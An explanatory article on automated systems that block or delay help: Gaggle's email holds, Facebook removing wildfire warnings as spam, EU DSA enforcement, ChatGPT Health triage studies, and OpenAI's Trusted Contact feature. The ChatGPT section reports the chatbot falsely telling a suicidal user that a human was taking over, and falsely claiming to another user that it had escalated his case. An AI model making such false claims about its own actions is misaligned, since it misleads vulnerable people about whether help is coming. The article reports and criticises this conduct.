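Ordinary mail servers follow a stricter rule. Under RFC 5321, Klensin's 2008 standard, a server that accepts a message must deliver it, pass it on or report the failure. If a temporary fault prevents delivery, the server should keep trying, generally for at least four or five days, before it stops and notifies the sender. A server can also refuse a message at the outset, in which case the sending server must report the failure.

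The standard allows messages to be dropped without telling the sender only in rare cases, and an email containing the phrase "my mental health" is not close to being one of them. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the standard, has since drafted a revision that keeps the duty to deliver a message or report the failure.

A student's email to a teacher in the same district may never leave Google's systems, so the standard might not formally apply to it. But students learn from ordinary email to expect that a message will either arrive or come back, so Gaggle should at least have told them when it held one. A notice that reads "your message was blocked" could hurt a student who has just confided in someone, so it should also give a crisis line number and suggest speaking to the teacher directly.

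### Delivering the email and alerting staff

A better design would deliver the email and also alert staff. The mail system would send the original to the teacher and a copy to the scanner, so the scanner could not withhold the email.

| What happens | If the software holds the email and alerts staff | If the software delivers the email and alerts staff |
|---|---|---|
| It flags a request for help | Administrators see it, but the teacher doesn't | Both see it |
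| It misses a request for help | Only the teacher sees it | Only the teacher sees it |
| It flags a harmless email | The email arrives late or never | The email arrives, and staff check a false alarm |
| Nobody reads the alert | Nobody at the school sees the email | The teacher still has the email |
| The scanner breaks | The email may get stuck | The email arrives without an alert |
| It flags an explicit image sent to a student | The student doesn't see it | The student sees it |

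Holding an email does better only in the last row, so the district could deliver every email that a student sends to a staff member or to a parent whose address the school has on file, and let the software hold only certain messages to other students. This rule would be a pass-through property, because the mail system can check it from the addresses alone.

But students also confide in each other, and a rule based on addresses wouldn't protect an email that tells a friend "I want to die". For messages between students, the software could hold images and threats but deliver anything about self-harm. It would sometimes misclassify messages, so it should notify the sender whenever it holds one and release it if no reviewer has looked at it within, say, 15 minutes. This would let some harmful messages through.

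When the teacher and the administrator both see the email, each may assume that the other is dealing with it. The alert should name the teacher who received the email and make one person responsible for contacting the student. The alert is still necessary because a teacher may not read an email sent on Friday night until Monday, and staff need to be on call to receive it. In Lawrence, many alerts at first reached principals outside school hours, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school board approves renewal of Gaggle software* (2024). A board member said that staff had since fixed the notification process.

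The loss of privacy is the hardest harm to avoid, because an administrator would still learn what a student had chosen to tell one teacher. Alerts can also reveal more than the danger. Gaggle may have outed LGBTQ students in North Carolina and British Columbia to their families and school officials by flagging messages about their sexuality or mental health. For less urgent messages, the software could alert the teacher first, and a counselor only if the teacher didn't respond within an hour. This would respect the student's choice but delay help if the software had underestimated the danger.

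Some students will avoid the monitor whatever the district does. The counselor in Vancouver said that students "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". A student who writes to a teacher from a personal account has a good chance of reaching the teacher, but if the teacher is asleep, nobody else gets an alert.

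## Facebook's removal of wildfire warnings as spam

Facebook's spam filter comes between people who post and their potential readers, much as Gaggle came between students and the adults they wrote to. In parts of the rural American West, residents who smell smoke often check a local Facebook group first. Fire agencies, sheriffs and volunteers post evacuation orders and shelter addresses there, and residents ask about missing relatives. Most of these posts warn people in danger rather than ask for help, but a post from someone trapped by a fire would go through the same filter.

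In the summer of 2024 Facebook removed many emergency warnings as spam. Reporters collected more than 40 examples, from at least 20 fires and Hurricane Debby, for The Washington Post's *Facebook is blocking emergency warnings as wildfires roar through West* (2024). Many linked to or included screenshots from Watch Duty, a widely used wildfire alert app, or linked to official sites such as those of the US Forest Service and Cal Fire, California's fire agency. Volunteers, fire and sheriff's departments, news stations and disaster charity workers were among those who lost posts.

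### What senders and readers saw

On September 8, 2024, a fire started near an apartment complex in Clearlake, California. Less than 20 minutes later, firefighters were evacuating hundreds of people, and by evening the fire had displaced about 4,000. Lauri Hutchinson, a retired firefighter who now coordinates fire safety, posted what she knew on her local fire safety council's Facebook page and kept adding updates about evacuations. Then a retired sheriff's deputy asked her why she had deleted the post. Facebook had removed it and left a private note in its place, telling her she had apparently "tried to get likes, follows, shares or video views in a misleading way".

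Facebook gave spam as the reason for nearly every removal. But users complained that it didn't alert them when a post disappeared from public view, and some found out from their readers. The readers got no notice, so for them this was a silent drop. It may have been worse than that, because the deputy assumed that Hutchinson had deleted the post herself, and a resident who assumed the same could reasonably conclude that the danger had passed.

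Danilla Sands runs a fire and emergencies group with 37,000 members in nearby Mendocino County. On September 3, a fire spread along both sides of a freeway in Ukiah, and her first post about it disappeared. She noticed about half an hour later, when panicked residents messaged her to ask which neighborhoods might be in danger. Her next post stayed up, but it came after a 35-minute delay. The residents also told her that the county's alerts, which were moving to a new app, weren't working well.

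Repeated removals led to penalties. Chase Wink, who runs another local fire page, lost about 30 posts in a month, and Facebook suspended the accounts of two people who had received too many warnings from the company. Facebook also repeatedly deleted daily updates from a page the Forest Service had created for a fire near Leadville, Colorado, and then suspended the page. Firefighters spent about a week testing ways around the filter. Angela Oakley, a manager with the American Red Cross, stopped sharing information during emergencies because she was afraid of losing her page. A count of removed posts would not include information withheld for this reason.

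Oakley and about ten others said they had repeatedly contested Facebook's decisions and never heard back. A spokesperson for Meta, Facebook's owner, told the Post that the company was "investigating this issue and working quickly to address it". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 796*, users had already complained, but Meta acknowledged the problem only after the press asked about it. Disaster groups believed something on the platform had changed in June. Meta doesn't appear to have published a fuller explanation since.

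### Why a warning looks like spam

Meta hasn't said which signals led its filter to remove these posts. Spam filters in general look for behavior typical of spammers, and people in a disaster behave in much the same way.

| What a spam filter looks for | Why spammers do it | Why people do it during a fire |
|---|---|---|
| Many near-identical posts | One spammer runs many accounts | Volunteers copy the same evacuation order into several groups |
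| The same link, over and over | The link leads to a scam or earns money | Everyone links to the same official map |
| A sudden burst of posts | A program posts as much as it can before someone stops it | The fire moves and the orders change |
| A new account or page | The platform closed the old ones | An agency creates a page for one fire |
| Appeals to share | Each share spreads the scam for free | Neighbors may not have seen the warning |

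The firefighters in Colorado probably looked even more suspicious once they began testing workarounds, because spammers also reword their posts until one gets through.

If a platform misjudges a single link, it can remove thousands of posts. The Dominion Post's *Without warning, Facebook wrecked a news account* (2024) reports that in April 2024 Facebook erased every link to the Kansas Reflector, a nonprofit news site, including those other users had shared. A filter that makes the same mistake about a wildfire app can remove nearly every post that links to the app and still look accurate overall. If a platform gets a billion posts a day and wrongly removes all 40,000 that link to one app, its overall error rate rises by only 0.004 percentage points. Optus's outage did not show up in its national total of emergency calls either, so a platform should count removals separately for each linked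 site. A jump in removals of links to Cal Fire should alert an engineer within minutes.

Better spam detection wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because some false posts deliberately imitate warnings. In a letter to Meta, *Full Fact's Hoax Post Investigation*, Frankel (2025) reported that nine hoaxes had spread through local groups in at least 47 British communities. The hoaxes included invented warnings about a serial killer and a knife attacker. A hoax and a real warning can share every feature in the table, so the software would have to check the facts, and in the first minutes of a fire there may be nothing online to check them against.

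### The pandemic posts of March 2020

Facebook had made a similar mistake four years earlier. On March 17, 2020, users found that it was removing links to reputable news stories about the coronavirus as spam. The day before, Facebook and other technology companies had promised to promote authoritative information about the virus. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, confirmed that automated systems had blocked valid posts by mistake, and by the next day the company had restored them all, according to the security company Sophos.

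Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, suggested that the software might be going wrong because the company had just sent its human moderators home. Facebook denied that staffing had anything to do with the problem but didn't explain what caused it.

Facebook fixed the 2020 fault in about a day, but the wildfire removals went on from June to September. The 2020 fault affected posts about the biggest news story in the world, and well-known people complained about it publicly. The wildfire removals affected one small community after another, and each may have looked like an isolated mistake. A platform that relies on public complaints to find its errors will therefore tend to fix them last in the places with the fewest people.

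Meta still blames its systems for such mistakes. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) describes restrictions on a protest coalition, a Florida Senate candidate and the campaign of Brazil's president.

### How software sorts reports of danger

Facebook users who see a death threat, or an adult soliciting a child, can report it to moderators, but software also processes these reports. On a large platform, the software typically merges duplicate reports, compares images with known illegal ones and scores each report. Depending on the score, it may remove the reported post, close the report or queue it for a person to review. Facebook said in 2020 that its software ranked posts for review by how fast they were spreading, how severe the harm could be and how likely they were to break the rules. Ranking by speed of spread is useful for rumors,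 but a death threat in a private message may never spread beyond its recipient.

Outsiders know little about how often software closes user reports that nobody has read. In their *Letter to Meta*, US senators Luján, Rosen and Heinrich (2025) asked the company to describe its review process and expected response time, and whether it had hired more reviewers. They were worried because Meta had relaxed its rules, and they cited a study which found that in one year Meta had correctly taken down 277 million posts that the new policies would leave up. If each of those posts drew one report and a moderator spent 30 seconds on it, the work would take about 1,150 full-time staff. Meta could afford to hire them, but those posts are only part of what users report.

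The closest thing to an answer is a preliminary finding by the European Commission, which enforces EU law on large platforms. In April 2026 it found that Meta's tool for reporting users under 13 took up to seven clicks to reach and that reports frequently got no follow-up, according to The Paypers' *EU finds Meta in breach of DSA over minor access failures*. The finding doesn't show whether a person had read the reports that got no follow-up.

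Passing every report on would leave the police to sort them. American platforms must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, which forwards the reports to investigators. If software sent 1,000 reports a day to a unit that could investigate 50, a report about a child in immediate danger might wait behind hundreds of duplicates and mistakes. Police can also take longer to act on reports that no person has checked. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that an investigator should have obtained a warrant before opening images that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed. Other courts have disagreed, but where the ruling applies, police may be able to act sooner if a moderator has already viewed the image.

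A button labeled "someone is in danger now" would let a platform guarantee that a person will read every report made with it within, for example, ten minutes. Some users would abuse the button, so pressing it should never remove a post automatically. In July 2024 Facebook took down scores of posts by In-Depth Solomons, a newsroom in the Solomon Islands, as spam. Meta blamed a "technical error", but OCCRP (2024), a network of investigative journalists that includes the newsroom, quoted an expert who thought users had most likely reported the posts as spam.

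### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. Four of its duties concern reports and removals.

| Subject | What the platform must do | What the duty leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Let anyone report illegal content easily, confirm receipt and tell them the decision | Software may decide, if the platform discloses this |
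| Reasons | Tell the sender why it removed or demoted a post | The platform doesn't have to tell readers |
| Appeals | Have qualified staff supervise decisions, which software may not make alone | Software can still make the first decision, and there is no fixed deadline for the appeal |
| Threats to life | Promptly tell the authorities if it becomes aware of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety | A suicidal post usually doesn't suggest a crime |

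The EU's Digital Services Act wouldn't have covered Hutchinson's post in California. Even in Europe, it would have let software remove her warning immediately and a person restore it days later. The Act requires platforms to give reasons for removing a post, except when the post is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means spam. A wildfire warning isn't commercial, so its sender would have a right to reasons, but a platform that trusted its filter's spam label might not give any.

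The duty to report threats applies once the platform "becomes aware" of the information, but the Act doesn't specify whether a classifier's high score counts as awareness. If a score doesn't count, a platform could reduce its legal duties by having fewer people read reports.

The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram lacked a simple way to report illegal content and an effective way to challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The platforms appeared to use "dark patterns", designs that confuse or discourage users, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*. Meta denied breaking the law.

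That part of the case ended on November 30, 2026, when the Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users will be able to reach the reporting tool in two clicks, instead of 11 to 20, and choose a category such as fraud instead of giving a legal explanation. People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files. None of the promises listed in EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) limits how long a report can wait for a person to review it. Shorter forms will probably produce more reports, so the wait could grow.

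The Commission said closing this part of the case didn't mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting, and that it could open new proceedings. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the Commission currently has no open case on Meta's content moderation or complaint routes. The founder of Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, told Ströbele Romero that Meta should explain who will review the evidence users attach and how much of the review it will automate.

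Other parts of the investigation continue, including those on disinformation and the visibility of political content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). On December 3 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads. It criticized Meta's measures against fake accounts that post these ads in bulk, often automatically, and its tools for reporting them. Meta can reply before the Commission decides, and a fine could reach 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). These findings add to the pressure on Meta to catch more spam, and a stricter filter could remove more genuine warnings.

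### Trusted senders, disaster rules and quick appeals

A list of trusted senders, exempt from the spam filter, would have protected the established pages of fire agencies and sheriffs. Callers can fake a phone number, but Facebook knows which account wrote a post, so an impostor would have to steal a listed account to use the exemption. The Forest Service's page for the Leadville fire was new and wouldn't have been on the list, so a listed agency should be able to vouch for a new page immediately.

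Volunteers such as Sands are harder to list, and there are far more of them. Facebook could list websites too, and leave up any post whose only link goes to a listed site. Anybody could then share a Cal Fire map. A hoaxer could attach the same map to a false story, but readers who opened it would at least see accurate information. The rule wouldn't protect screenshots, or a resident's post that says "the bridge is out, go north" without a link.

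Relaxing the spam rules during a declared disaster would protect that resident, but the declaration may come too late. Firefighters in Clearlake were evacuating people within 20 minutes, and governments rarely declare a disaster that fast. An evacuation order, or even the first dispatch of fire engines, would be a better trigger.

Relaxed rules would also help hoaxers when a hoax can do the most harm. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, false posts included AI-generated footage and politically motivated claims, according to KQED (2025). Facebook could reduce this risk by leaving doubtful posts up with a label and a link to the official map. Some people would still believe a false evacuation route, so moderators would have to remove posts once they had identified them as hoaxes.

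A fast appeal to a human could help anyone, listed or not, because the moderator would judge the post itself. But the sender has to notice the removal first, which took Sands about half an hour. Even with a 15-minute appeal, her warning would have been offline for about 45 minutes.

Some of Meta's users can't reach a person. Meta suspended the page of a small Brazilian newspaper with 45,000 followers after an AI system flagged three job listings as fraudulent. Brazilian journalists in this position describe endless loops with a chatbot, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine*. Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, wrote that people with disabled accounts often can't appeal or find the process "opaque, impractical or unavailable", according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal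 news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

It would be safer to restore a post as soon as the sender appeals and have a moderator check it afterwards. Spammers would appeal too, so Facebook could limit this to one post at a time from accounts that have belonged to a local group for at least six months. Hutchinson and Sands would probably have qualified. A resident who joined the group that afternoon would still have to wait for a moderator, unless the post contained only a link to a listed site.

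None of this helps until someone notices that a post is missing. Sands tells her members to get information from several places, but says the group is "still the number-one place people go". Groups could list the county's alert page and a local radio frequency in their descriptions before fire season, so that residents already know where else to look.

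## ChatGPT as the first place people ask for help

Unlike a resident whose Facebook post disappears, someone who asks ChatGPT whether their chest pain can wait until morning may not have tried to tell anyone else. ChatGPT can't block a call to an ambulance, but its advice may determine whether they make one. If they don't call, no dispatcher will know they needed help.

More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI figures in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). Suppose one in 1,000 of them needs emergency care immediately. If ChatGPT told 5% of those people to wait, 2,000 people a day would get dangerous advice. Some of them would have waited anyway, and ChatGPT probably also sends some people to the hospital who had planned to stay home, so its net effect could be good or bad. Researchers have mostly tested the advice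 itself, using written cases.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, a team led from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) describes the test, for which the team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as lab results.

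The team put each of the 60 cases to ChatGPT Health under 16 conditions, which produced 960 answers. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative had played the symptoms down, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as having no insurance or transport. Each prompt asked for one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
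- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Three physicians who co-wrote the study independently set the correct level from medical guidelines and agreed closely. They accepted two neighboring levels for half of the cases.

ChatGPT Health rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were, which medical researchers call under-triage. In each of those cases, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also rated some cases as more urgent than they were, and gave the right answer for only 35% of the cases that patients could safely monitor at home.

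The 52% represents 33 errors in 64 answers about just two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. These were the only conditions in the main test for which the emergency room was the sole correct answer. Asthma accounted for 28 of the errors. The other five were about ketoacidosis, and all came from the version with lab results, perhaps because some of the results looked reassuring.

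After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four more textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Including these would lower the error rate on emergencies from 52% to 17%, but neither figure is the true rate, because both depend on which emergencies the team chose. The same reviewer pointed out that the 16 conditions rarely changed the answer, so the test amounts to far fewer than 960 separate trials.

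The asthma errors are still worrying. ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned signs that the patient was struggling to breathe, then reassured the patient because they could still speak in full sentences. A patient who believed this might not seek help until they could no longer do so. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was little help in identifying errors, because it averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones. A rule that sent only low-confidence cases to a nurse would have caught few of the errors.

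A relative's comment playing down the symptoms had an effect only in the borderline cases, where the physicians accepted two levels of urgency. In those cases, the share of answers that differed from the baseline rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 40 borderline answers that changed, with or without the relative's comment, 21 became less urgent. Only three of the 480 borderline answers fell below the lower acceptable level. Race, gender and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect, although the test was too small to rule one out.

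### Banners that appeared unpredictably

ChatGPT can show a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 crisis line. In one of the team's cases, a patient described suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt gave only symptoms and history, but in none when the prompt also included normal lab results, which are no evidence that a person is safe from suicide.

The team then tested seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, again in two versions each. The banner appeared in only four of the 14 versions, and in 41 of the 224 answers. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, says in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", meaning they appeared more reliably for patients in less danger.

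The evidence that the banner appeared less often in more severe cases is weak. It appeared in 16 of 96 answers when the patient had mentioned a specific method, and in 23 of 96 when the patient had active suicidal thoughts but no method. All 23 came from a single scenario. Ramaswamy and colleagues also told their reviewers that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity. It is safer to conclude that the banner was unpredictable, which is still a serious problem.

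ChatGPT Health's written advice was more reliable than its banner. Only one of its 64 answers to psychiatric cases with one correct level of urgency recommended less urgent care than the physicians did. But a person in crisis may not read to the end of a long answer, and a banner puts the phone number where they can see it.

A banner shown by mistake does little harm, since it takes up a few lines of the screen and doesn't interrupt the conversation. OpenAI could therefore show it whenever a message might concern suicide, and keep a small link to local crisis lines on the screen at all times. People might stop noticing the link, but it would still be there if the classifier missed a message about suicide.

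### The multiple-choice objection

According to Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*, OpenAI said the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model. OpenAI also says ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but that disclaimer doesn't stop people from using it to decide whether to go to the hospital.

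The objection about typical use is more serious, and a reviewer had raised it before publication. Patients don't write in the format the team used, and a chatbot that has to choose a letter can't hedge or ask a question. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and didn't test other prompts, but they argued that real patients' incomplete messages would probably lead to even worse results.

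Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did so in two studies, reported in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Three of them, David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera of Macquarie University in Sydney, had published the initial study and blamed the multiple-choice format for the failures.

That study tested five models (GPT-5.2, two versions of Claude and two of Gemini) on 17 new scenarios. The researchers ran 1,275 trials in the exam format and 850 in which the models could reply freely to messages that sounded like a patient's. In matched comparisons, accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher with the natural messages, at 70.1%. The difference was much larger for one asthma case. GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models each chose the emergency room in at most six of 25 attempts when they had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency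 care in all 25 when they could write freely. The two Claude models got it right every time in both formats.

The natural messages differed from the exam prompts in several ways at once, and the scenarios weren't from the original test. So the researchers ran the original 60 cases through six models, varying the wording and the answer format separately. This time, natural messages with free-form replies did slightly worse.

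| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Under-triage in the emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter, with an explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Like a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Like a patient's message | A letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

The emergencies are the same asthma and ketoacidosis cases that produced the 52%. After these results, the researchers withdrew their general claim that natural messages fix poor triage, and they now argue that the format can make a chatbot look better or worse.

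The 50% figure partly reflects how the answers were scored. Two language models converted each free-text answer into one of the four letters. When a patient had symptoms of ketoacidosis but no lab results, the chatbots typically told them to check their glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scoring models often marked this as C, the same letter as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". About 60% of all the free-text answers made emergency care depend on information the chatbot didn't have. A physician on the team reviewed 23 free-text answers and rated 20 as clinically safe.

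The critics are right that the scale hides an important difference, because advice to be seen today is much safer than advice to be seen within two days. But conditional advice also gives a sick person more to do, and somebody with ketoacidosis may be confused or out of test strips. The words "or if you can't check" matter a great deal because they mean that a patient who can't complete the test should go to the hospital. A chatbot should include such a default whenever it makes emergency care depend on a check.

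Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, the product people use, and found that in January 2026 it usually chose the wrong lettered answer for a dangerous asthma attack. Their design can't measure how often it tells real patients to wait. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the measured error rate depends heavily on the test format, but they couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia, so their results don't show that it is safe.

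They also found one case, an asthma patient who gave only symptoms, in which the models mostly failed to choose the emergency room whether they picked a letter or wrote freely. The physician who reviewed the answers didn't agree that this patient needed the emergency room, so part of the dispute is between doctors. Both teams stopped after the chatbot's first reply, although a real patient could have answered its questions.

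### Tests of later models

A larger comparison supports the finding that chatbots sound less urgent in conversation. In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 527 clear-cut cases, presenting each case both as a multiple-choice question and as a conversation. All 12 models under-triaged more often in conversation. The rate rose from 8.5% to 17.8% for GPT-5.4, from 7.1% to 25.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 16.5% to 28.6% for GPT-5-mini, which is the model behind ChatGPT Health according to Ramaswamy and colleagues' log.

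A language model again judged how urgent each conversational answer was, so it may have marked down some sensible same-day advice. These results still make it hard to argue that multiple-choice tests generally exaggerate the danger.

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested chatbots in conditions closer to ordinary use. In July 2026 they typed 150 questions about breathing and lung problems into the chatbots' public websites and let them answer freely. Physicians who didn't know which chatbot had written an answer scored it on a five-level scale that separates immediate care from same-day care. On the 50 most dangerous questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than needed 8% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

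This is the best evidence so far on whether such advice is safe, because it avoids both the forced letter and the automated judge. It covers only one branch of medicine, and its 8% error rate comes from just four errors in 50 questions, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. The team also asked every question twice. ChatGPT-5.5's answers were clinically consistent for 94% of the questions, but for about one in 17, the quality of the advice varied between the two attempts.

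In psychiatric triage, chatbots missed fewer emergencies and raised many more false alarms. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that the chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were. Of the chatbots' 786 errors at all levels of urgency, 763 were too cautious. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to overrate the urgency of other cases most.

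In the emergencies they missed, the chatbots often detected that the person was deteriorating badly, but recommended care within 24 to 48 hours because the person had no active suicidal intent or wasn't violent. They reported high confidence in all 23 of these answers, so escalating only low-confidence cases would have caught none of them.

Performance in real use may be worse, because a language model wrote the test messages and included every relevant fact. Half of the messages were longer than 560 words, and people in crisis often write much less. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health chatbot. The researchers note that OpenEvidence, another medical chatbot, under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test.

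None of these tests measured what people do after reading the answer. Healthcare Brew mentions an earlier British study, with a different design, in which general-purpose chatbots triaged users incorrectly most of the time. A chatbot could reduce the harm from its mistakes by ending every answer about symptoms with the specific signs that mean the person should call an ambulance immediately. The patient with asthma would then know what to watch for, even if the chatbot had underestimated the attack.

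### A human who never took over

A chatbot that recognizes the danger can still mislead the person about who is coming to help. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate of Texas A&M University, died by suicide on July 25, 2025, after talking to ChatGPT for more than four and a half hours. His parents sued OpenAI that November. *‘You’re not rushing. You’re just ready’*, a CNN report by Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera, draws on nearly 70 pages of chats from his last hours and excerpts from thousands of earlier pages.

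The reporters quote an exchange from early July. Shamblin wrote about not wanting to exist, and ChatGPT replied, "i'm letting a human take over from here". It said this person was trained to support him and told him to "hang tight". When Shamblin asked whether it could do that, ChatGPT said it couldn't, and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became very heavy. On his last night, ChatGPT again told him that a human would take over.

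The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT doesn't appear to have had any such feature. It also alleges that ChatGPT didn't give Shamblin a crisis line number that night until he wrote again after this second promise. OpenAI told CNN that it was reviewing the filings and had updated its default model in early October to better recognize distress and guide people toward real-world support. The statement CNN published doesn't address the promised transfer.

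ChatGPT's account of the message isn't reliable evidence of where it came from, because chatbots also invent explanations of how they work. ChatGPT had told Allan Brooks just as convincingly that it had escalated his conversation within OpenAI. If the promise to Shamblin was a fixed message, an engineer could have removed it in minutes. If the model composed it, OpenAI would need to train the model not to make such promises and check its replies for them.

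The same rule would work in both cases. ChatGPT may tell someone that a human is taking over only after a human has accepted the conversation. Software can check exactly whether a human has accepted, because the human's system can send back a confirmation. Recognizing every way of phrasing a false promise is harder, so OpenAI should also run scripted conversations and count how often ChatGPT says a human is taking over when no transfer has happened.

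"Hang tight" also gave Shamblin a reason to wait. A chatbot that can't transfer a conversation should say so as plainly as the bounce-back message does when a text to 911 fails, and give the crisis line's number.

The Shamblins want a court to make ChatGPT end conversations automatically when users discuss suicide. This would stop the chatbot from encouraging anyone further, which the family accuses it of doing. But it would also be fail-closed, like Britain's filter for silent 999 calls. The person would be alone again, and nobody else would know about the danger. It would be safer for ChatGPT to stay in the conversation, say nothing that encourages suicide, and keep the crisis line on the screen. The family also wants mandatory reports to emergency contacts, which would bring in a real person.

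### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a voluntary feature, first offered in May 2026, that lets adult users choose someone for the company to alert if the user seems to be in serious danger of self-harm. The feature extends an earlier system that alerts parents about teenagers whose accounts are linked to theirs.

| Step | How the chain can stop | Privacy reason for the step |
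|---|---|---|
| The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings | The user hasn't heard of the feature, or has nobody to name | The user chooses whether anyone finds out |
| The contact accepts an invitation within a week | The contact declines or overlooks it | Nobody receives sensitive news without agreeing to |
| Software flags a conversation about self-harm that seems serious | The software misses it | Staff don't have to read everyone's chats |
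| ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start talking to them | The user removes the contact or stops writing openly | OpenAI doesn't alert anyone behind the user's back |
| Trained staff review the situation, ideally in under an hour | They misjudge it or take too long | A false alarm doesn't expose the user |
| ChatGPT sends the contact a short email, text or app notification | The contact is asleep or doesn't notice it | The message omits the chat, so the user's words stay private |
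| The contact checks on the user | The contact underestimates the danger or can't reach the user | The user talks to somebody they chose |

OpenAI explicitly cites privacy only to explain why the notification leaves out chat details. The other reasons in the table are sensible inferences. Some people would stop confiding in ChatGPT if they thought it might report them, and then neither the software nor a human would detect the danger.

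Each step reduces the number of users who get help. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of users in serious danger have a contact who has accepted, the classifier flags 80% of their conversations, reviewers confirm 90% of those, and 70% of the contacts see the message in time. Only about 5 in 100 users in danger would get help this way. Perfect detection would raise this to about 6. If detection stayed at 80% but half of these users had a contact, it would rise to about 25. OpenAI could therefore probably help more people by asking every adult user whether they want a contact than by improving its classifier.

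Alerts can also arrive too late. Shamblin's last conversation began just before midnight, and he sent his last message at 4:11 a.m. An hour-long review could have finished in time if the software had flagged the conversation early. But the message about a human taking over appeared only near the end, when an alert would have come too late. The contact would also have had to notice the alert in the middle of the night.

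OpenAI lets users name only one contact, and its announcement doesn't mention any way for the contact to confirm that they are responding. OpenAI could let users name three people and ask each to tap a button if they can help. If nobody taps it within ten minutes, ChatGPT could tell the user that it hasn't reached anyone and urge them to call a crisis line. This wouldn't reveal more of the chat, but more people would learn that the user might be in danger.

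The user also needs to know what happened after the warning. ChatGPT truthfully tells them that OpenAI "may" notify the contact, but they might wait for a call that never comes because a reviewer decided against sending the notification. ChatGPT should tell them when it has sent the notification, and until then it should encourage them to contact somebody themselves. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT already suggests how to begin that conversation, and these suggestions are the only part of the feature that still works if every later step fails.

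### The laws in California and New York

New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. New York's took effect that November, and California's, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. Both prohibit companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The protocol must include a notice that refers the user to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line.

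New York requires reasonable efforts to detect such thoughts, and its attorney general enforces the law. California also requires the protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Companies there must publish their protocols online, and anyone injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, they must also give the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual count of how many times they referred users to a crisis service.

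These laws make the chatbot show a phone number, but they don't require the company to have a human review the conversation or to alert anybody. This respects the user's privacy and is cheap enough for small companies, but it does little for someone who can't bring themselves to call. Trusted Contact goes further than either law requires.

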